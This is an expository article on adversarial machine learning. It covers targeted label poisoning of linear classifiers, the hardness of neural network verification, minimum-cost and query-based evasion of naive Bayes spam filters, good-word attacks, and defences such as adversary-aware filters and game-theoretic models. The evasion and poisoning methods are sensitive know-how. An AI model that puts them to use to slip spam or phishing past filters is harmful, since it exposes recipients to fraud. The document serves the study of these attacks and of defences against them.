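Poisoning can be hard to analyse even when the classifier's score is a simple sum. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can change only training labels and wants a particular input to end up in a particular class. It defines robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and also puts that input in the attacker's chosen class. The paper shows that deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and such a method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which none is known.

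The proof starts from one of those problems, which is to choose the fewest towns on a map so that every road has a chosen town on at least one end. Each town becomes a negative training example with its own feature. Each road becomes a positive example with the features of its two towns and one extra feature. The attacker wants the classifier to label an input negative when it has only the extra feature. The road examples can then stay positive only if at least one town on each road has a feature with a positive weight, which requires the attacker to change that town's label. An attack that changes the fewest labels therefore also finds the smallest set of towns.

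The published proof sketch does not account for the constant in the classifier's score. For three towns joined in a triangle, a weight of 9 on every feature and a constant of −10 give the attacker the desired result without changing any labels. Adding enough positive examples in which every feature is zero can repair the argument, because these examples rule out a negative constant.

Because the exact minimum number of label changes is hard to find, Gupta and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper limit. For the lower limit, they split the training data into small parts, find the exact minimum for each part and add these up. This works because any successful set of label changes must also succeed within each part. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the target input with the attacker's label, train an ordinary linear classifier, and count the original examples it gets wrong. Changing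 those labels would make the classifier fit the data perfectly.

The method was tested on 15 data sets. In one case, changing two training labels was enough for some linear classifier to misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. On census data with 80,136 training examples, the upper limit averaged 2,542 label changes, about 3%, and the lower limit averaged 87, so the true number could be anywhere between them.

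The definition also requires only that a suitable linear classifier exists, and training may produce a different one. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels identified by the upper limit and retrained, the new model assigned the target input to the attacker's class about 99% of the time or more on tweets, but only 33% of the time on the census data and 17% on handwritten digits. Naive Bayes produces one particular linear classifier from a given training set, so the hardness result doesn't directly apply to it. Counting gives the effect of any proposed set of label changes, though finding the best set may still take a long search.

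### Checking a neural network

Certifying a naive Bayes prediction against $k$ edits only requires adding up $k$ numbers. In a ReLU network, each unit is either active and passes its input through, or inactive and outputs zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to check, but $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete.

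Their algorithm avoids many of the combinations by deciding a unit's state only when necessary. They used it on 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, where trying every combination would mean checking about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. They proved, for example, that a network would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close enough and on a collision course.

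Verification tools have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the required property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. Many of the problems concern small changes to a single input, so solving one gives little information about how the network behaves on other inputs.

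Even at that scale, the same tool failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. For one of the networks, it failed to finish 14% of the checks. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

One way to verify a neural network is to check every region of inputs on which it is linear. For a network with $d$ inputs and one layer of $n$ hidden units, the number of regions can grow like $n^d$. With 1,000 hidden units, this is roughly a million regions for two inputs and $10^{30}$ for ten. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method does essentially better in the worst case, under a standard assumption about how long hard logic problems take.

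*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves, again under a standard assumption, that no exact method is guaranteed to be fast on average even after a little random noise is added to the network's weights, so the difficulty does not depend on finely tuned weights. Both theorems are about worst cases, and ordinary trained networks may be easier to verify.

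### Why researchers chose naive Bayes

Naive Bayes was also a practical choice. Dalvi and colleagues chose it for its simplicity, efficiency and excellent performance, and mention spam filtering in particular. Bian and colleagues note that it is widely used in fields such as software testing, education, bioinformatics and cybersecurity. Spam filters also suit research on poisoning because, as Costa and colleagues note, their owners retrain them on data that an attacker partly controls.

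Some problems are computationally hard even when the classifier is naive Bayes. Finding the lowest-cost evasion when edits have different costs is at least as hard as the knapsack problem. Equilibria between a filter and a spammer are generally intractable to compute. Finding the fewest training entries to corrupt to put several predictions in doubt at once is NP-complete.

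## How does an attacker find the cheapest change that fools it?

An attacker who knows the weights of a naive Bayes filter needs a set of edits that together lower the score by at least the gap. Usually many sets work, and some cost much less than others. Dalvi and colleagues worked out how to find the cheapest set, which they call the minimum cost camouflage.

For each feature $i$ and each other value $v$ it could take, let $W_i(x_i, v)$ be the cost of the change and $\Delta_{i,v}$ its gain, the amount by which it lowers the score. Let $\delta_{i,v}$ be 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 if not. The cheapest camouflage solves

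$$\min \sum_i \sum_v W_i(x_i, v)\,\delta_{i,v} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \sum_v \Delta_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v} \ge \text{gap} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_v \delta_{i,v} \le 1 \text{ for each } i$$

The first condition requires the total gain to be at least as large as the gap, and the second stops a feature from taking two new values at once. This is an integer linear program, a problem that minimizes a sum using whole-number choices. It is linear because the gains of separate edits add up.

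### The best value can cost more

An obvious method is to keep making the change with the most gain per unit of cost until the message gets through. It doesn't always find the cheapest camouflage. Suppose the gap is 4 and the spammer can make three changes:

| Change | Gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1.50 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

A has the highest gain per unit of cost, so a greedy spammer makes that change first. This leaves a gap of 1, which either B or C can close, for a total cost of 3.5 and a gain of 5. Making only B and C gives exactly the required gain of 4 and costs 3.

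This is equivalent to the knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items that fit. Here, the items are the changes that the spammer leaves out. All three changes together have a gain of 7, and the spammer wants to save as much as possible by leaving out changes with a total gain of up to 3. Leaving out A saves 2. Leaving out B or C saves 1.5, and leaving out both would give up too much gain, so the spammer leaves out A. Any knapsack problem can also be translated into an evasion problem of this kind, so a fast method for solving all such evasion problems would solve every knapsack problem quickly too. Because the knapsack problem is NP-hard, Dalvi and colleagues' problem is also NP-hard.

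Greedy choice is optimal when every change costs the same, because the largest gains cover the gap in the fewest changes. It is also optimal when every change has the same gain. In other cases, with yes-or-no features, the greedy spammer overspends by at most the cost of the last change. This is because taking the best value first would be optimal if the spammer could make part of a change, so the changes before the last one cost no more than the true minimum. In the example, the last change cost 1.5 and the spammer overspent by 0.5.

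A spammer who needs dozens of low-cost words can therefore use the greedy method and still come close to the minimum cost. *On Approximating (Sparse) Covering Integer Programs* (2018) likewise notes that the greedy method is a good approximation for knapsack problems in general when each item's cost is small compared with the optimal total. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (2013) reports that other fast methods guarantee a cost of at most twice the minimum.

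### Finding the exact minimum

NP-hardness gives a filter little protection here, because knapsack problems are hard only when their numbers have to be very precise. Dalvi and colleagues round all the log-odds to whole multiples of a small unit, so the gap becomes a whole number $g$. Dynamic programming then solves the problem by building up from smaller versions of it.

Let $F(i, w)$ be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least $w$ units when the spammer can change only the first $i$ features. For feature $i$, the spammer either leaves it alone or changes it to some value $v$, so

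$$F(i, w) = \min\Big\{F(i-1, w),\; \min_v \big[W_i(x_i, v) + F(i-1,\, w - \Delta_{i,v})\big]\Big\}$$

The cost is zero when $w \le 0$, since nothing remains to be done, and infinite when $w$ is positive but no features are left. For the example, the costs are:

| Changes available | Lower score by 1 | By 2 | By 3 | By 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | impossible |
| A, B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
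| A, B, C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The last entry compares two options. Lowering the score by 4 without C costs 3.5. Using C costs 1.5 and leaves the spammer to lower the score by 2, which costs another 1.5 according to the row above, for a total of 3. The method finds this lower-cost option without trying every combination.

The running time is at most proportional to $g \sum_i |X_i|$, where $|X_i|$ is the number of values that feature $i$ can take. For yes-or-no features, doubling the vocabulary only doubles the running time. Halving the rounding unit also doubles it, because $g$ doubles. With a unit of 0.01, a gap of 5.54 becomes 554 steps, which a computer can handle easily.

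Some messages don't need the search. If repeating the change with the largest gain per unit of cost until the budget ran out wouldn't close the gap, no real set of changes can. With a budget of 2 in the example, the spammer could gain at most $2 \times 1.5 = 3$, which is less than the gap of 4. Dalvi and colleagues use this test to discard such messages early. They also discard any change to a feature if another change to the same feature has the same cost and a larger gain.

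### Twenty words on a linguistics mailing list

Dalvi and colleagues tested their attack on Ling-Spam, a public collection of emails. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues assembled it in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* because publishing a real inbox would violate someone's privacy. It contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that Androutsopoulos had received.

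They assumed that delivering a spam message is worth 20 to the spammer, who will therefore spend up to 20 on disguising it. They then tried three sets of rules:

| Scenario | What the spammer can do | Limit | Spam missed (of 481) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing | None | 94 |
| Add words | Add words not already in the message, at a cost of 1 each | 20 words | 481 |
| Add length | Add words at a cost of 0.1 per character | 200 characters | 477 |
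| Synonyms | Replace words with synonyms, at a cost of 1 each | 20 replacements | 408 |

These figures are for a filter whose owner considers blocking a legitimate message ten times as bad as delivering a spam message. Before the attack, the filter caught 387 of the 481 spam messages. When the spammer could add 20 words, it caught none. It wrongly blocked two legitimate messages in every case, because the spammer changed only spam.

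Adding words was a greedy search because every word carried the same penalty. Dalvi and colleagues describe adding them in decreasing order of log-odds, but that would put the most spam-like words first, so they must mean the reverse. The synonym attack took its replacements from WordNet, a database of words grouped by meaning. It did less damage, probably because few words had many synonyms. It also had to work with the text already in the message, whereas the other two attacks could add any innocent word in the vocabulary.

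Computing how to disguise a message took under 5 milliseconds on average when the spammer added words or replaced them with synonyms. It took about half a second when the spammer tried to minimize the number of characters added, and longer for messages with very high scores, because the spammer then had to weigh short words against more effective long ones.

On a second collection, in which 789 of 1,431 emails were spam, the attack got enough spam past the filter that the penalty for delivering it exceeded the value of all the filter's correct decisions.

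These results are close to a worst case because the simulated spammer knew every probability in the filter, and Ling-Spam's legitimate mail covers a narrower range of topics than most people's. A word like "syntax" is presumably common on a linguistics list and very rare in spam, so adding it would disguise spam better there than in an ordinary inbox. Androutsopoulos and colleagues themselves recommended the collection only for preliminary conclusions about personal email.

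A filter set to block less legitimate mail is also easier to evade. In the four-word example, adding "meeting" and "thanks" to the message with "free" and "winner" lowers its score by 4.74. That isn't enough to get it below a threshold of zero, but it is enough if the threshold is 1.70, because the message then starts only 3.84 above it. In a brief test on real mail, Lowd and Meek found that filters that wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate messages were more vulnerable to added words than filters that wrongly blocked 10%.

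### Where the costs come from

The cheapest camouflage depends on the cost assigned to each change, and Dalvi and colleagues chose these costs themselves. A cost of 1 per word is convenient, but they did not measure how much each changed word reduces a spammer's sales or test whether the disguised messages still worked as advertisements.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, tried to base the cost of a change on how long it takes. They studied detectors of phishing websites, which impersonate real ones to steal information. The detectors use 30 features, each of which can look suspicious, neutral or legitimate. A cost of 1 means the site's operator can make the change within a day, such as changing how links appear on the page, and a cost of 4 means the change takes weeks, such as building up visitor traffic.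 The attacker could only make features look more legitimate.

The researchers compared logistic regression with three methods that combine many decision trees. For the tree methods, the effect of several changes isn't the sum of their separate effects, so the researchers searched through combinations in order of cost until one fooled the detector. This took 0.3 seconds for the median site, since there were only 30 features and most solutions were low-cost. The median minimum cost was 2 for all four detectors, although their accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. A cost of 2 is enough to make one easily changed feature look legitimate instead of suspicious. Most of the changes involved the same few features.

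The figure of 2 depends largely on the costs assigned to each change. When Allagan and colleagues multiplied the cost of the easy changes by four, the median for one of the tree methods rose to 8, though the three most frequently changed features stayed the same. So the ranking of weak points seems more trustworthy than the cost itself. Their data set is also old and lacks many of the signals that current detectors use. A greedy search did nearly as well as the exact one. Even when the attacker could test only 50 variations of a site, the share of sites still caught at a budget of 2 was at most 8 percentage points higher.

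Adding up the attacker's effort feature by feature also misses attacks that change many features at once. In *So Far, So Good*, an early essay on Bayesian spam filters, Graham expected rewriting to be the only trick likely to work, but thought it would take spammers too much effort. He doubted they could sell a mortgage without words like "refinance". Language models have since made rewriting cheap. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) reports a cost of about 0.17 cents per message in a small experiment.

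### What an attacker can learn from verdicts

Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek gave their attacker only one message that the filter blocks, one that it delivers, and the ability to submit others and see whether they are blocked. Each verdict shows whether the score is above the threshold, but not by how much.

When the score is additive, an attacker can learn about untested messages by seeing which test messages the filter blocks. Suppose two messages are identical except that one contains "meeting", and the filter delivers that one and blocks the other. Then "meeting" lowers the score, and adding it to any other message would lower that message's score by the same amount. If the words interacted, the two results would reveal much less about other messages.

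An attacker can always find such a pair. If the attacker turns the blocked message into the delivered one by changing one feature at a time, the verdict must flip at some step. The versions just before and after that step differ in a single feature, and both may be close to the threshold, where small changes affect the verdict.

When the features are measurements that can take any value, the attacker can do almost as well as someone who knows all the weights. With a linear score and a linear cost, the cheapest attack changes only one feature, the one with the largest ratio of weight to cost:

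$$\text{minimum cost} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\max_i |w_i|/a_i}$$

Here, $w_i$ is the change in the score when feature $i$ increases by one unit, and $a_i$ is the cost of that unit. Changing any feature other than the one with the best ratio of weight to cost would move the score less for the same cost. A knapsack problem is hard because items must be taken whole, and this difficulty disappears when the attacker can change the best feature by any amount. The attacker can estimate the weights by measuring how far each feature has to move before the classification changes, since a feature with twice the weight has to move half as far. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost this way, using a number of test messages that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

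This result covers Gaussian naive Bayes when each feature has the same standard deviation in both classes. It also assumes that a feature can take any value, but an attacker can't reduce a message's length below zero words, however good the ratio is for that feature.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to classifiers for which either the blocked inputs or the delivered inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Gaussian naive Bayes with unequal standard deviations qualifies if the same class has the larger deviation for every feature. If some features vary more in spam and others more in legitimate mail, it may not qualify. Nelson and colleagues' attacker searches directly for a cheap change that gets the message delivered, without first estimating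 all the weights. For linear scores, one version of the search also needs fewer test messages than Lowd and Meek's method.

### Yes-or-no features

A spammer can only include a whole word or leave it out, which makes the filter's weights much harder to learn. Suppose three words have weights of 3, 5 and 9, a fourth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter blocks any score above 10. The first three words can add up to 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 or 17. Adding 0.5 never takes any of these totals from 10 or below to above 10, so the spammer can't find out by testing messages whether the fourth word raises or lowers the score. If the threshold were 12, the spammer could tell, because the filter would deliver a message that scores 12 and block one that scores 12.5.

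When there are many words, deciding whether such a revealing pair exists is NP-complete, even for someone who knows the weights. Lowd and Meek proved this by reduction from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

An attacker doesn't need to know every weight, because the sign of a word's weight doesn't matter if the word can never change a verdict. Lowd and Meek proved that when every change counts equally, an attacker can find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a polynomial number of tests. The attacker starts with a message that gets through and treats it as the original spam plus a long list of changes. They then drop any change that isn't needed, replace two changes with one wherever possible, and stop when neither step works.

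The factor of two holds because, if another disguise used fewer than half as many changes, its best change would have a larger gain than the two weakest changes in the current one combined. The attacker could then have replaced those two with it. The method can still stop too early. Suppose the gap is 4 and the attacker has three changes with a gain of 1.4 each, while two unused changes have a gain of 2 each. Dropping a change leaves a gain of only 2.8, and swapping two changes for one leaves 3.4, so the attacker keeps three changes even though the two unused ones would be enough.

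To test this, Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could add or remove only 23,000 English words. The one exception was that it could also use other text in the two starting messages to find the first revealing pair. They ran the attack 1,000 times each on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy (logistic regression) filter.

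| | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of words changed | 23 | 10 |
| Largest number of words changed | 723 | 49 |
| Median cost compared with the minimum | 1.14 times | 1.17 times |
| Highest cost compared with the minimum | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Median number of test messages | 261,000 | 119,000 |

The disguises were much closer to optimal than the theorem guarantees. However, the table leaves out the runs in which the attacker never found a revealing pair, which were 16% of those against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real attacker could probably avoid this failure by starting from different messages.

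A quarter of a million test messages is a lot for disguising one email. Restricting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut the median to 25,000 for naive Bayes, but the attacker then had to change 34 words instead of 23. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows which features the filter uses and can create any combination of them. This is fairly realistic for words, but a spammer has less control over some of the information that mail servers add.

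### Good words that work on many messages

A spammer would rather have one list of innocent words to add to every message. In their paper on good words, Lowd and Meek used the same Hotmail data to estimate how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. These words were more typical of spam than of legitimate mail, partly because spammers had already been adding random words. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a similar failure in a 2004 test on another filter, where only 0.04% of spam padded with random words got through. Common English words lowered the spam score, but the spammer needed at least 845 of them.

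It worked much better to choose words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam. No test messages are necessary, since a spammer can compare public texts with a public archive of spam. Submitting test messages reduced the number of words further:

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public texts, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| Any words that tests show to be good | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
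| The best words that tests can find | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

The spammer runs the tests once and can then use the list on every message. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 tests reasonable for someone sending 10 million emails, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

The figures in the first row come from different public texts. Against naive Bayes, the best list came from Reuters news articles, at 112 words, and the worst from messages on USENET, an early network of discussion groups, at 257. Against maximum entropy, USENET gave the best list, at 149 words, and Reuters the worst, at 735. So a list that works well against one filter can work poorly against another, even when both filters have linear scores and the same training data.

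Lowd and Meek don't explain the reversal, but they point out that comparing a word's frequency in two collections is almost how naive Bayes calculates its weights. A spammer with similar mail can therefore approximate the filter's weights by counting words. A maximum entropy filter fits its weights jointly, so a word's frequency alone is a less reliable guide to its weight.

### More accurate, but with more extreme weights

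When both filters wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But an attacker who could run tests could fool it more easily, using nine well-chosen words instead of the 29 needed for naive Bayes.

The difference comes from the extreme weights. Lowd and Meek scaled both sets of weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the blocking threshold. The average innocent word then lowered the score by about 0.02 in either filter, but the strongest innocent feature lowered it by 0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and only 0.13 in naive Bayes. Getting that message through therefore takes at least two features in the maximum entropy filter and at least eight in naive Bayes. An attacker who has to guess will mostly pick words of ordinary strength, so the few exceptional ones mainly help an attacker who can run tests and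 find some of them.

Lowd and Meek trained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacker then needed 60% to 100% more words, but still fewer than against naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might have helped, but they expected it to make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found. They let simulated spammers add up to 100 good words per message, drawn from lists of 1,000. With the best words added, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam and maximum entropy blocked 99.9% less. After retraining on examples of the disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. However, the spammers didn't get to look for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek assumed, and said they hoped, that a filter's owner could retrain it faster than spammers could find new words.

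## What happens when the classifier expects the attack?

Retraining repairs a filter after spammers have found words that fool it, but Dalvi and colleagues tried to anticipate the attack. If spammers know the filter and choose the easiest disguise, the filter's owner can compute the same disguises and look for them in incoming mail. For each incoming message, the adversary-aware filter works out which original spam messages a spammer would have changed into that message, then adds up the probabilities of those originals.

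Disguises change only one of the quantities in Bayes' rule. The share of spam in the mail stays the same, and so does the distribution of legitimate messages, because spammers don't alter those. What changes is the probability that a spam message looks like $x'$ when it arrives. If $A(x)$ is the message a spammer sends when the original is $x$, that probability becomes

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \,:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

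The sum includes $x'$ itself if a spammer would send it unchanged, either because it already gets through the filter or because disguising it would cost more than the spammer would gain. Naive Bayes, trained on mail from before the attack, estimates each $P(x \mid \text{spam})$.

### Two messages with "free"

In the four-word filter example, suppose spammers can add only one word to a message. A spam message that contains only "free" has a score of 1.09, so the filter would block it. The spammer adds "meeting", the most effective word, and the score falls to −1.45.

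A message arrives with the words "free" and "meeting". In the original spam, 1.9% of messages contained exactly these two words and 35.9% contained only "free". After the attack, both groups contain exactly "free" and "meeting", so they make up 37.8% of spam, compared with 4.0% of legitimate mail. Plain naive Bayes still uses 1.9%, so it gives the message a spam probability of 19% and delivers it. The adversary-aware filter uses 37.8%, so it gives the message a probability of 82% and blocks it.

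The two filters also classify messages with "free" alone differently. The plain filter blocks them, including the 6.0% of legitimate mail that takes this form. If every spammer adds "meeting", no spam takes this form, so the adversary-aware filter delivers these messages. Legitimate senders gain overall, because the filter stops blocking 6.0% of their mail and starts blocking a different 4.0%. An attack can therefore reduce false positives, because spammers who disguise their messages stop sending mail that looks like certain legitimate messages.

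A spammer who doesn't add "meeting" now gets through too. The effects of edits are also no longer additive. Adding "meeting" to a message with none of the four words still lowers its score by 2.54, but adding it to a message with "free" changes the verdict from "deliver" to "block". The new filter uses naive Bayes's probabilities but is not a naive Bayes classifier.

### Finding the possible originals

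With thousands of words, the filter can't check every message that might have been the original. Dalvi and colleagues narrowed the search by noting that the disguise that takes the least effort contains no unnecessary changes. Undoing any one of its changes must therefore put the message back above the threshold, which rules out many features immediately.

They also proved that if $x'$ is the cheapest disguise for some original message, it is also the cheapest disguise for any version in which the spammer has made only some of the changes. If one of those versions had a cheaper disguise, the spammer could have used it for the original too and spent less. (The proof assumes that changing a feature in two steps never costs less than changing it directly.) The filter can therefore test changes one at a time. If undoing a single change gives a message that a spammer would not have turned into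 $x'$, the filter can skip every original that involves that change.

Let $G$ be the set of yes-or-no features that pass this test, and let $x'_{(i)}$ be the received message with feature $i$ switched back. The total probability $S$ of all the disguised originals then lies between two limits:

$$\sum_{i \in G} P(x'_{(i)} \mid \text{spam}) \;\le\; S \;\le\; P(x' \mid \text{spam})\left[\prod_{i \in G}\left(1 + \frac{P(x'_{(i)} \mid \text{spam})}{P(x' \mid \text{spam})}\right) - 1\right]$$

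The lower limit counts only originals that differ from $x'$ in one feature. The upper limit counts every combination of the features in $G$. It has this simple form because naive Bayes multiplies the features' separate effects on the probability. In the example, $G$ contains only "meeting", so both limits equal 35.9%.

If the lower limit is high enough to block the message, or the upper limit is too low to block it, the filter doesn't need to search further. In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues used only the lower limit. It worked well, and classifying a message took less than 5 milliseconds on average.

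### Results against the expected attack

The test used the Ling-Spam collection and the three kinds of attack described earlier, with a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message. Without an attack, plain naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones.

| Attack | Spam missed by plain naive Bayes | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter | Legitimate mail blocked by adversary-aware filter |
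|---|---|---|---|
| Add words | 481 | 93 | 0 |
| Add length | 477 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 1 |

The defence completely cancelled the effect of added words but recovered less of the loss from synonyms. Dalvi and colleagues don't explain the difference. With a penalty of 1,000, the adversary-aware filter missed 164, 165 and 229 spam messages in the three scenarios and blocked no legitimate mail.

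The simulated spammers did exactly what the defence assumed. They attacked the plain filter, using the same costs as the defender's calculation, and never learned that a different filter was classifying their mail. The results therefore show how well the defence works when the defender predicts the attack perfectly. A real spammer might find the new filter's own weak spots, such as the undisguised message with "free".

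### Round after round

Dalvi and colleagues also studied repeated rounds of attack and defense. After each round, the spammers trained a new naive Bayes model on the current filter's classifications and used it to compute their next disguises. The filter's owner used the same model to predict those disguises. The model performed about as well as the filter it imitated, so it was a reasonable target for the spammers.

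The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the contest never reached a stable result. When spammers could add words, the filter's average utility (the value of its correct decisions minus the penalties for its mistakes) alternated between two values.

The weights of the innocent words cause this. Suppose spammers always add the best available word, until it occurs in 60 of the 98 spam messages in the four-word example, and the next model learns only from the latest round of mail:

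| Model | Weight of "meeting" | Weight of "thanks" | Word spammers add next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.08 | −1.61 | meeting |
| After round 1 | +0.42 | −1.61 | thanks |
| After round 2 | −2.08 | +0.20 | meeting |

Once spammers have used "meeting", it looks like a sign of spam, so they switch to "thanks". "Meeting" then disappears from spam and becomes a good disguise again. (Dalvi and colleagues write that the abandoned words get high log-odds, but only low log-odds would bring spammers back to them.)

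The problem arises partly because each model is trained only on the latest round. If the model in this example were trained on both rounds together, the weights would be −0.20 for "meeting" and −0.35 for "thanks", and neither word would help a spammer much. Dalvi and colleagues didn't test this, and their spammers had thousands of other words to try.

### Why not compute the equilibrium?

Game theory offers another way to end the cycle. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, so a filter owner who found one would have no reason to keep reacting.

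Finding an equilibrium is hard because there are so many possible filters. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ different messages, and a filter can block or deliver each of them, which makes $2^{2^n}$ filters. Five words allow about 4.3 billion. The best general methods for finding Nash equilibria can take time exponential in the number of strategies, so their running time can be triply exponential in the number of features. Dalvi and colleagues found an easier case, in which every change to a message either lowers the attacker's utility by one unit or is impossible. An equilibrium then always exists and can be found in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. But that number doubles with each extra word, and the calculation requires the exact probability of every message.

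They had a practical objection as well. An equilibrium strategy assumes that the opponent plays perfectly, and real spammers don't.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) solved a simpler game completely. Their attacker picks a pattern of behaviour $v$ from a finite list and receives a reward $R(v)$ whether or not it is caught. If the defender detects the attack, the attacker incurs a penalty $c_d$, which is the same for every pattern. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also incurs a penalty for false alarms.

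Under these assumptions, the defender can ignore almost all classifiers. The payoffs depend only on how likely the defender is to flag each pattern, and in equilibrium a more rewarding pattern is at least as likely to be flagged as a less rewarding one (provided that ordinary users sometimes produce both). The defender can achieve any such probabilities by choosing at random among rules of the form "flag everything with a reward of at least $t$". With 30 patterns, this cuts the choice from about a billion classifiers to 31.

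The random choice has to leave the attacker indifferent between the patterns in use. If being caught costs 10, a pattern that pays 2 more than the next one must carry a detection probability 20 percentage points higher. The attacker, in turn, largely imitates ordinary users. For patterns that the defender flags only some of the time, the attacker's probability of choosing $v$ is

$$\alpha_v = \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{c_{fa}}{c_d} \cdot P_N(v)$$

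where $p$ is the probability of facing an attacker, $c_{fa}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $P_N(v)$ is how often ordinary users produce the pattern. At that rate, the defender's expected gain from flagging $v$ equals the expected cost of false alarms.

In most cases of interest, this game has no equilibrium without randomization, because an attacker can avoid whatever a fixed rule flags. This may also be why the players in Dalvi and colleagues' game cycle through strategies, since each responds to the other's last move with a fixed strategy. The defender's equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the attacker does, which partly answers the objection about imperfect opponents.

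The solution doesn't cover spam filtering, however. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that a spammer earns nothing from a message the recipient never sees, whereas their model assumes attackers keep the reward even when they are detected. Their assumptions fit fake news or malicious apps better, because these do some of their damage before anyone removes them. The model also doesn't use naive Bayes. It requires the frequency of each whole pattern of features among ordinary users, and the features can depend on one another in any way.

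### Who knows the spammer's costs?

Both models assume that each side knows the other's costs and rewards. Dalvi and colleagues thought that in practice each side could at least make a rough guess. In *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) regard the assumption as unrealistic in security. A later paper by members of the same group adds that adversaries try to conceal this information.

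Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, advises only the defender. The attacker still tries to do as well as possible, but the defender doesn't know the attacker's aims and so assigns probabilities to them. These lead to a probability $P(x \to x')$ that a spammer with the message $x$ would send $x'$. The filter then blocks $x'$ if

$$\frac{P(\text{spam}) \sum_x P(x \to x')\,P(x \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})\,P(x' \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

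exceeds the odds at which blocking becomes worthwhile. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, shows that Dalvi and colleagues' rule is the special case in which every $P(x \to x')$ is 0 or 1.

In the four-word example, suppose a spammer adds "meeting" to a message containing only "free" with probability $q$, and otherwise sends it unchanged. If $q$ is below 17%, the filter blocks only the undisguised version, as plain naive Bayes does. Above 66%, it blocks only the disguised version, as Dalvi and colleagues' filter does. Between these values, when the spammer's choice is more uncertain, it blocks both. It then catches the undisguised message that Dalvi and colleagues' filter misses, but it also blocks both groups of legitimate mail, about 10% of the total.

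The probabilities $P(x \to x')$ come from simulation:

1. Train naive Bayes, or another model that estimates how common each message is in each class, on mail that nobody has tampered with.
2. When a message arrives, list the originals that could have led to it, given a limit on the number of words a spammer adds.
3. For each original, draw a possible spammer at random. This means drawing the gain from getting through, the loss from being blocked, the cost of adding a word, the appetite for risk, and the spammer's own estimate of how likely the filter is to block each version.
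4. Work out which version that spammer would send, and repeat many times. The share of simulated spammers who send $x'$ is the estimate of $P(x \to x')$.
5. Put these estimates into the ratio above and compare it with the threshold.

The spammer's estimate in the third step is the hardest to model because it depends on what the spammer thinks the filter's owner thinks the spammer will do, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues stop at the first level and draw the estimate from a distribution centred on the filter's probability that the message is spam. The width of that distribution represents the owner's uncertainty about the estimate.

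### How well the forecasts work

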